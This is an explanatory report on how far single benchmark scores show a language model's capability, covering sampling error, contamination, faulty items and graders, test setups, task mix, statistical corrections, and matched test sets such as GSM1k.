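# Does a single benchmark score measure what a language model can do? Evidence from controlled test sets

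## What a benchmark score is and what it is taken to show

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, run their models on benchmarks and publish the results, usually as one number per benchmark. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) trace the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that held a measuring rod at a known height.

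Benchmarks have influenced the direction of AI research as well as measuring its progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods on it, and the result helped dry up the field's funding. In 2012, a neural network outperformed competing systems by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs. This result started the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's language models.

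Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Most benchmarks are static, meaning every model gets the same items. The headline score is the number that developers report, usually the percentage of items the model passes.

### From one item to a headline score

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems, about 1,000 of which are the test set. People wrote the problems, which take two to eight steps to solve, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all.

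*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives a sample problem from the training portion, which asks how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The evaluator puts the problem into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model writes out some working and a final number. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the answer passes. Here the grader is a short program that passes the answer if the final number matches the stored answer, 72, and fails it otherwise. The evaluator repeats this for every test item and averages the results, so 900 passes in 1,000 give a headline score of 90%. The working does not affect the score, and Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning.

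*SWE-bench* applies the same scheme to much larger tasks. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) assembled 2,294 software repair tasks from the public records of 12 popular open-source Python projects. They started from about 90,000 code changes proposed to those projects. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported problem, and at least one of the project's automatic tests failed before the change and passed after it.

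OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a typical task. A user of SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, reports that the function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The model receives this report and the project's entire code, which averages 438,000 lines across the benchmark, and must write a patch, a set of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. One test calls kernS on the same input and checks that it returns the right expression. Other tests passed before the patch and must still pass, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks something else fails. The headline score is the percentage of tasks resolved. In the original paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%, or about 45 tasks. Ten months later, the leading systems resolved 20%.

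### From score to capability

A score of 90% on GSM8K means that a model correctly answered 90% of roughly 1,000 problems. People care about the score mainly as evidence of the model's capability, which is how well it does on the whole range of tasks the benchmark represents. Inferring capability from the score depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure.

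Inferring ability from a benchmark score takes two steps. The first is from the fixed set of questions to similar questions. *New Report* (2026), a statistical guide for evaluators from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The second step is from similar questions to a broader ability. SWE-bench items are bug reports in Python projects, so using a SWE-bench score to claim that a model is good at software engineering extends the result to design, maintenance and much else that no SWE-bench item contains.

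Labs treat benchmark scores as evidence of ability because scores are central to how they release and market models. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Labs also use scores to assess risk. In 2024, OpenAI included SWE-bench among the evaluations for determining whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomous action under its internal safety rules. Although marketing tempts labs to overstate a model's abilities, a score that is too low may be the worse mistake in a risk assessment, because it can make a capable model seem harmless.

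Companies choosing between two models use benchmark scores because they can rarely try both on their own work for months, and the scores are already available. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes benchmarks as particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, and lists procurement among the decisions these evaluations inform.

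The EU's AI Act treats benchmark results as evidence of a model's capabilities. As the European Commission's *Article 51* page summarizes it, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk under the Act if technical tools and methods show that it has high-impact capabilities. Benchmarks are among those tools, and the Commission's *Recital 111* adds that they should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality and capabilities. A proposal for applying the rule, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, uses principal components analysis to reduce scores from a range of existing benchmarks to a few underlying numbers, which it treats as a measure of capability. Combining benchmarks should reduce the effect of any one benchmark's quirks, but it cannot remove a fault that they all share.

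### Five things that come between them

Five things can make a benchmark score an inaccurate measure of a model's capability: chance in the choice of items, contamination, faulty items or graders, the test setup, and a mix of tasks that differs from real use.

A benchmark score depends partly on chance, because other items could have served just as well. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A lucky draw raises a model's score and an unlucky one lowers it. By Miller's formula, a model that scores 90% on 1,000 independent items has a margin of error of just under two points either way. On the 164 items of the programming benchmark HumanEval, the same score has a margin of between four and five points, which is wider than many of the gaps between models that developers advertise.

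Contamination is the presence of test items, or close versions of them, in a model's training data. It inflates scores because the model can recall an answer that it would otherwise have to work out. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none of those posted later. Public benchmarks are prone to contamination because anyone can copy their items into training data, and OpenAI thought SWE-bench's tasks were likely to be in the training data of models trained on internet text. NIST has since started a program that keeps its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

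Faulty items and graders can raise or lower a score. The paper that introduced GSM8K contains an example. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six; three people drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five. They drink 22 of the 36 cans, which leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk, so the stored answer is 11. A model that answers 14 is marked wrong, and one that answers 11 has either made the same mistake or seen the solution. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems had serious errors. Wrong stored answers lower the scores of good models, as do tests that reject valid repairs, which are common in SWE-bench by OpenAI's count. A lenient grader raises scores by passing bad work, such as a right number reached by bad reasoning. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks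 Test Reliability?*, found that errors in stored answers also hide models' real failures, because an evaluator who sees a strong model miss a few easy items can blame the test.

The test setup is the prompts, tools, software and computing budget used to run a model on a benchmark. A poor setup hides ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-item subset of SWE-bench with an early version of the software that gives a model its files and passes on its edits, and 28.3% with better software. A setup can also inflate a score by giving the model too much help. Claude 2's score rose from 1.96% to 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human programmer had edited, which an engineer facing a new bug would not know. They called this setup less realistic and ran it only for analysis. A score reported without its setup is therefore hard to interpret, and even harder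 to compare with another lab's.

The last of the five remains even if every item is sound and new to the model, because the benchmark's mix of tasks may differ from the mix in real work. Suppose a model resolves 90% of short repairs and 30% of long ones. On a benchmark with four short repairs to every long one, it scores 78%. In a company where the two are equally common, it would resolve 60%. If the benchmark's tasks were harder than the company's, the score would instead understate how well the model would do there. SWE-bench leans toward short work. The programmers who screened it for OpenAI judged that 77.8% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. It may be harder than a job in another respect, because the model cannot ask the person who reported a bug what they meant. The mismatch is greater for professional exams. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Eriksson and colleagues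 quote, object that a lawyer does not spend the day answering bar exam questions, and that such exams give too much weight to the things language models do best.

Contamination inflates scores, while the other four sources of error can inflate or depress them. These errors can also cancel out, so a benchmark with some leaked items and some wrong answers in its key may yield a nearly accurate score by accident, and nobody could tell this from the score alone.

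### Saturation and misranking

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated if the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems attainable. It uses the term "stagnation" if the leaders are bunched together well below the ceiling. Saturation may be good news, since it also happens when models have mastered a task.

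Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the first and fifth models by the gap's standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio, so it approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation. That count depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of test items. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, it replaces the number of items with its square root, so a test of 1,000 items is treated as if it had about 32. Scores of 92% and 88% on such a test are therefore classed as highly saturated, although the gap is about three standard errors wide by the ordinary formula. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The benchmarks' order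 from least to most saturated hardly changed, which makes it a more reliable result than the count.

Developers stop reporting scores on saturated benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, or MATH-500, a mathematics test. A missing score can have other causes, such as cost or an unflattering result.

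Misranking means placing the weaker of two models above the stronger, and scores can be wrong without causing it. If leaked items add five points to every model's score, all the scores are wrong but the order is right. If they add eight points to a model whose true score is 80% and nothing to one whose true score is 84%, a buyer comparing the two picks the wrong model. Some evidence suggests that rankings hold up better than scores. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, researchers trained the best-known ImageNet designs from scratch on a deliberately messy set of web images and got the same ranking, while accuracy figures generally fail to carry over even between similar datasets. But those designs were all trained on the same images. Language model developers each choose their own training data, so it is much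 more likely that the test appears in one model's training data and not in another's.

### What "controlled" means

A single headline score cannot show which of the five causes is at work, because all of them affect it. A controlled test set can isolate one. The builder changes one feature of the set, holds the rest constant, and attributes the change in score to that feature. For example, the builder could give Natalia 64 friends instead of 48 and leave every other word alone. The solution method stays the same, and the answer becomes 96. If a model passes the first version and fails the second across many such pairs, its score on the originals depended partly on those particular numbers.

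A controlled test set must change one thing and hold the rest constant. Larger numbers may make the sums harder, in which case part of the drop in score reflects difficulty. Holding the rest constant is harder still when writing new items to match old ones, so *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, which introduces a new counterpart to GSM8K, compares the two sets on human solve rates and number of steps. Control is also easier with a three-sentence word problem than with 438,000 lines of code.

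Researchers have built controlled test sets by writing matched tests, changing the names, numbers or wording of old items, planting known errors in correct material, and deliberately adding test items to training data. They have also audited items, graders and setups, compared rankings across benchmarks, and compared scores with results in real work.

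## What measurement theory and statistics say a single score can support

### Construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which no instrument measures directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They tie validity to the claims people base on a benchmark's scores, so the same scores can be valid for one claim and not for another. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but want a clearer argument for treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

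Several kinds of evidence bear on validity. The items should cover every important part of the ability, and the scores should predict how models do in realistic settings. Scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and much less with scores on tests of different abilities.

A benchmark's results can cast doubt on what it measures. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used factor analysis, which groups items by which models tend to pass them, to examine BabiQA's 1,000 deduction items. These are short puzzles such as "Wolves are afraid of mice. Emily is a wolf. What is Emily afraid of?" The items fell into three groups that largely matched the animal in the correct answer. The animal would not matter if the models differed only in their skill at deduction, so part of the difference between their scores seems to come from a tendency to name certain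 animals.

### How benchmark papers justify their tests

Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, reviewed how often benchmark makers argue that their benchmarks are valid. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen out papers that were off topic or tested no models, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers draw from it.

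Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure. Reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested because the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Across all the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

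Developers often chose items for convenience. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% relied partly on such data. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on it would be a poor guide to how the model does with larger numbers.

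The review's figures are rough where they depend on judgment, such as the share of definitions that are contested. When two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 16.0% figure is probably more reliable, since it is easier to check whether a paper reports a statistical test. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI labs released without a conference paper, and it gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight. A benchmark may be valid even if its paper never argues that it is, but readers then have less reason to think so.

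### Scores as inferences

In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on a theory of what capability is. They want evaluators to state that theory first, then derive their estimation method from it.

The usual practice of averaging passes and failures fits classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early 20th century. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

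φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and has nothing to do with the true score, so repeated testing converges on θ. Jo and Wilson think that language models break this assumption, because the wording of an item can push a model's results consistently up or down. For item i with wording x, they write:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here s(xᵢ) is the effect of that wording. If evaluators use only one wording, repeating the test cannot separate s from θ. A true accuracy of 70% with a favorable wording that adds 10 points produces the same results as a true accuracy of 80% with a neutral wording. Jo and Wilson therefore test each item in many wordings and average the results.

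They tried this on seven small open models and eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over rewordings, by up to 15 points in either direction. The much stronger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini still showed gaps of up to 8 points. All of these models are now old, and the newest ones may be less sensitive to wording. The remedy also assumes that the effects of wording cancel out across all the natural ways of asking a question, so the "true" score depends on which rewordings someone judges to be natural.

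Jo and Wilson also consider a second theory, in which the chance of passing an item depends on the gap between a model's ability and the item's difficulty. Under this theory, passing hard items counts for more. On one task, a Qwen model that did well on the harder items led its rivals by much more in estimated ability than in accuracy.

Both methods address reliability, which means getting the same result when the measurement is repeated. Reliability does not guarantee validity. A model could pass BabiQA's items equally often in every wording and still pass some of them because it favors certain animals.

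### Chance in the choice of items

Luck in the choice of items affects even a valid benchmark. If a model passes a share p of n independent items, the standard error of its score, the typical size of this chance error, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score of 80% on 500 items is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the wider population of similar items. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

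That interval suits what NIST calls generalized accuracy. NIST found that the same formula gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the 500 items. With the items fixed, the only randomness comes from the model's answers, which can vary from one run to the next.

Miller splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into a part due to differences between items and a part due to the model's inconsistency on each item. Running every item several times and averaging the results reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from zero to one. Averaging two runs then cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

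The formula also leaves out the choice of grader. When a language model grades the answers, the score can change with the model chosen and the wording of its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than errors that took such choices into account, so the margins should have been about two to three times as wide. Adding items makes the mismatch worse because it shrinks only the part of the error that the formula includes.

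Ranking models by score on a leaderboard adds another distortion. When several models are about equally good, the one at the top was probably lucky with the items, so its score tends to be too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect using 173 models' results on SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, ranked the models on those tasks, and checked how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. After repeating this 5,000 times and rescaling to the full benchmark, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. By comparison, the record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points.

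Xu and colleagues also estimated an 80% range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold, and 13 models ended up in the top tier. Sharing a tier means only that the data are not enough to rank the models against each other, and they may still differ in ability.

### Comparing two models on the same items

The margin of error around a single score is a poor guide to whether one model is better than another. When both models are tested on the same items, a hard set lowers both scores, so much of the chance variation from the choice of items cancels out in the difference between them. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the two models' results on each item.

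Suppose models A and B take the same 500 items. A alone passes 5% of them, or 25 items, and B alone passes 3%, or 15 items. They both pass or both fail all the others, which therefore say nothing about which is better. A leads by 2 points. If a and b are the shares that only A and only B pass, the standard error of the lead is:

√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

With these numbers, the standard error of A's lead is √(0.0796/500), or about 1.3 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the result is compatible with B being slightly better. If A's true lead is 2 points and the models disagree this often, a test would need about 1,560 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

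If both models score around 80%, an unpaired comparison would give a standard error of about 2.5 points, so pairing halves it in this example. The gain is usually smaller. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a difference is typically about as large as that of a single score. For a score of 80% on 500 items, that is 1.8 points, the standard error for two models that disagree on about 16% of the items. A and B disagree on only 8%, so they are unusually alike, as two versions of one model might be.

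Averaging several answers per item helps comparisons between models more than it helps single scores. Wang found that variation in a model's answers to the same item typically adds more error to the difference between two scores than the choice of items does. On HumanEval, an unpaired comparison of single answers needs a lead of about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models item by item lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per item lowers it to between 2 and 4.

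### Variants of one question

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. That assumption fails when evaluators create many variants of one question by changing its names or numbers. A model that can solve one variant will probably solve the others, so each additional variant adds little information.

Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several members of each household. Their correction is the design effect:

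1 + (m − 1)r

In a benchmark, m is the number of variants made from each template, and r is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. If r is 0, the variants carry as much information as independent items. If r is 1, a model passes all or none of a template's variants, so each template counts as one item. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information.

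If a test set has 100 templates with 50 variants each and a within-template correlation of r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 5,000 items then give about as much information as 196 independent items. For a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.6 percentage points, whereas the simple formula gives 1.1. Ten variants per template would give the equivalent of about 182 independent items, so the other 40 add little. Even an unlimited number of variants could not exceed the equivalent of 200, so a substantially smaller margin would require more templates.

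The value of r varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports an r of 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of variants made from 100 GSM8K problems, and about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same software project. Two bugs in one project evidently have much less in common than two versions of one word problem. The 0.74 figure comes from a single small model, and Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which removes some of the noise and makes r higher than it would be for single answers.

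Qiu also showed that when r is high, drawing many problems from few templates makes scores less stable. The model's score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 100 different templates, but by 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. A developer using the second design could easily mistake a 10-point fluctuation for progress.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, has thousands of questions generated from a much smaller number of rules. Across 30 models, the correlation between a model's results on questions from the same rule was between 0.87 and 0.91, so the whole set was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this raises the margin of error at a score of 75% from 1.2 points to 7.5. The paper concludes that the scores cannot separate three leading models within a point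 of each other. A paired comparison would be the proper test, because margins around individual scores ignore the correlation between models' results on the same questions, but it would also have to account for the questions that share a rule.

Evaluators do not need to guess r if they know which items belong together. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations observed within each group of related items to the usual variance. The clustered error was about three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. The method works poorly with few groups. Qiu found that a similar correction, which resamples whole groups, produced 95% intervals that contained the right value only 53% of the time when 40 SWE-bench tasks came from two projects.

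### The mix of tasks

More items reduce chance error, but they cannot correct an unsuitable mix of tasks. A headline score is a weighted average:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Each a is the model's accuracy on one type of task, and each w is that type's share of the items. Whoever assembles the benchmark determines these weights, often unintentionally.

When a single score averages results on different kinds of error, the weights can decide which model scores higher. Suppose model A finds 90% of the spelling errors and 30% of the reasoning errors in a set of documents, while model B finds 70% and 60%. Model A scores higher only if spelling errors carry more than 60% of the weight.

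| Mix of errors in the benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% spelling, 20% reasoning | 78% | 68% |
| 20% spelling, 80% reasoning | 42% | 62% |

The models are the same in both rows, and all four scores are correct. The order flips when spelling errors make up 60% of the mix. A very large benchmark with the first mix would leave no doubt that A scores higher on that mix, but a publisher worried about faulty reasoning would still do better with B. The order can flip only because each model handles one kind of error better than the other model does. If A were better at both, it would lead under every mix.

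Such reversals occur in real data. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts the items of 54 existing benchmarks by subject and compares 15 open-weight models on them. It finds that 29.5% of model pairs change order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Some of those changes must be due to chance, because closely matched models will sometimes swap places on any two sets of items. The comparison is also extreme, since it replaces one subject entirely with another.

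*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) reports much smaller effects from a milder change. It keeps the half of each benchmark's items on which models from different families, but with similar overall ability, perform most alike. This reverses 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families, including those between models too far apart for a modest change of items to change their order.

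In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose a measure called Harmony to warn readers when an average hides uneven performance. They divide a benchmark into groups of items that a model treats similarly. Each group gets a weight that grows with its size and shrinks as the model's accuracy on the group moves away from the overall score. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, which measures how evenly they are spread on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 1 when the groups are equally large and the model does equally well on all of them.

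Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was one of the less even benchmarks because its biology questions outnumber those on physics, chemistry and geography. When the researchers removed items that were too similar to others, accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high Harmony but changed significantly on those with low Harmony.

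Harmony does not measure how large the gaps between groups are. On the 80/20 mix, models A and B both have a Harmony of 0.39 by the published formula, although A's two accuracies are 60 points apart and B's are only 10 points apart. The formula measures each group's distance from the average relative to the spread of that model's accuracies, so widening all the gaps by the same factor leaves the result almost unchanged. A reader choosing between A and B would learn more from the four accuracies.

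### Publishing results item by item

Most of these calculations are impossible with headline scores alone. Suppose one model scores 82% and another 80% on the same 500 items. If the better model passes every item the other passes, they disagree on 2% of the items, and the standard error of the lead is 0.6 points. If they never fail the same item, they disagree on 38%, and the standard error is 2.8 points. The same two scores are therefore consistent with either a clear lead or one that could easily be due to chance, and distinguishing between these cases requires the results for each item.

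Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluators should routinely publish these item results. Besides allowing better comparisons, the results can help identify bad items. On a sound item, models that do well on the rest of the test should pass more often than models that do badly. Jiang and colleagues checked 567 MMLU items against the results of 66 models and found some on which the stronger models did worse. Such an item may have a wrong stored answer or an ambiguous question, so a person should look at it. The group has started a public collection, OpenEval, with more than eight million results on over 225,000 items from 64 benchmarks.

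Missing data has limited outside checks. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic, could not treat each template separately because the original paper did not report results by template. SWE-bench does publish which tasks each system resolved, and the analyses by Xu and colleagues, by Wang, and by Qiu all used that record. Qiu found that results from three earlier systems were enough to predict how much precision a typical new evaluation would lose by drawing its 40 tasks from two projects. The median error of these predictions was 1%.

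The main objection to open data is the risk of contamination, so some researchers want benchmark makers to encrypt their items or keep them behind restricted interfaces. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favors those who already have access, and that open data helps outsiders detect leaks. Their reply is weaker for a benchmark that has not leaked yet. For many uses, though, evaluators could publish the necessary data without revealing any questions. Paired comparisons need only an ID for each item and a record of which models passed it, and clustered standard errors need only a label for each group of related items. Finding out why strong models fail an item would still require its text.

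### What the formulas leave open

Theory shows how each of these problems would distort a score, but estimating the size of the distortion requires measurements. The correlation of 0.5 between variants in the example above was assumed, and measured values range from 0.04 to 0.91. Similarly, the weighted average shows that a different mix can reverse a ranking, but only measurements can show whether the models on a particular leaderboard differ enough in their strengths for that to happen.

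The standard error does not account for contamination. Suppose a model that would pass 80% of unseen items has memorized the answers to a tenth of a 500-item benchmark. It would score about 82%, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. On a benchmark ten times as large with the same share of leaked items, it would get the same inflated score, but the margin would shrink to 1.1 points and the interval would exclude the true value of 80%. The most direct experiment for measuring how much leaked items raise real scores is to give the same models new questions that they cannot have seen.

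## New questions written to match an old test

A matched test is a new set of questions written to resemble an old benchmark in content and difficulty. The hard part is showing that a lower score on the new questions does not simply mean that they are harder.

### The rebuilt image tests

The design comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, often tuning their models on the same test images. Recht and colleagues took new images from the original sources and followed the original labeling instructions. Their test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

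All the models did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The top ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet ranked 64th on both ImageNet sets, and a straight line predicted the new scores well from the old ones:

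new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On this line, two models one point apart on the old test are 1.1 points apart on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so the gaps between models widened more.

Recht and colleagues split the rise in a model's error rate into three parts:

rise in error = overfitting + difference in difficulty + chance

Overfitting is the amount by which a model does better on the old test than on other images of the same kind. Chance could account for only about one point on a test of 10,000 images. The newest models lost the fewest points. If overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Their argument does not rule out overfitting that caused the same drop in every model's score.

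A second experiment showed that the way images are selected can change a test's difficulty enough to move accuracy by about 14 points. To check labels, Recht and colleagues had shown each image to at least ten online workers and recorded the share who agreed that it belonged to its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled images. Compared with the old test, accuracy fell by 11.8 points when they matched the old images' level of agreement, and by 3.2 points when they required at least 70% agreement. It rose by 2.1 points when they chose the images with the most agreement.

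*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports a flaw in the matching and compares it to sorting coins. Someone has a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. They flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that landed heads each time. Those coins have the same record as the trick coins, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

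Ratings from ten workers are noisy in the same way. The new images came from an unfiltered pool in which most images were less clear than ImageNet's, so a high rating for a new image was more likely to be due to chance. Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings from 40 workers per image. Average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the original ratings had been slightly higher for the new ones. Correcting for this bias explained all but 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop, so most of the apparent failure to generalize came from a mismatch between the two tests.

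### How Scale AI built GSM1k

The best-known matched test for language models is GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, built it in 2024 and described the process in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

Scale AI paid people in the United States to write the problems and barred them from using chatbots, since a language model might have reproduced GSM8K items from memory. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one with the same number of steps. The writers could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and could not paraphrase the examples. In one new problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24. The model has to work out the selling price per share, which is $44.

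The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and Scale AI discarded any problem where the two answers differed. That left 1,419, of which 1,375 passed a final quality audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and earlier work had found that models do worse with larger numbers. Scale AI therefore removed another 170 problems to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's, leaving 1,205. The people who wrote, solved and checked the problems received about $180,000 in total.

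### Checking that the new test is no harder

Scale AI used three checks to compare the difficulty of GSM1k and GSM8K. In the first, 19 people saw sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for picking out the GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, which could easily be chance, since guessing would give 20%. The result shows that the problems look alike, but similar-looking problems can still differ in how often a model gets them wrong.

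Scale AI also gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. They solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests that the new problems are about as hard or a little easier. With so few people, the margin of error is wide. Assuming the two averages are independent, the result is compatible with people solving anywhere from half a problem fewer to one problem more on GSM1k.

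The remaining check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on data from before GSM8K existed. Neither could have memorized it, so a lower score on GSM1k would suggest that its problems are harder. Scale AI found little difference, but the largest GPT-2 model solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, and scores that low can't be used to tell which test is harder. Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, a collection of text that also predates GSM8K, dropped more. It fell from 3.6% on GSM8K to 2.5% on GSM1k, and from 4.9% to 3.0% with a different prompt. These scores are also very low, but they are weak evidence that GSM1k is slightly harder for models.

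Checks with human solvers cannot show whether the old and new questions are equally hard for models, because what is hard for people may not be hard for models. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new images, while the models did worse on the new ones.

Other researchers have looked for stricter tests of whether a new question set matches the old one. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes a new counterpart to one category of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its makers required the new set to pass four tests of whether it could be distinguished from the original before they used it to measure how inflated 20 models' public scores were. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a similar audit of GSM1k, in which a classifier would try to tell the two sets apart using only features unrelated to memorization.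 Accuracy no better than chance would be evidence that the sets match. Such tests can detect differences only in the features they use.

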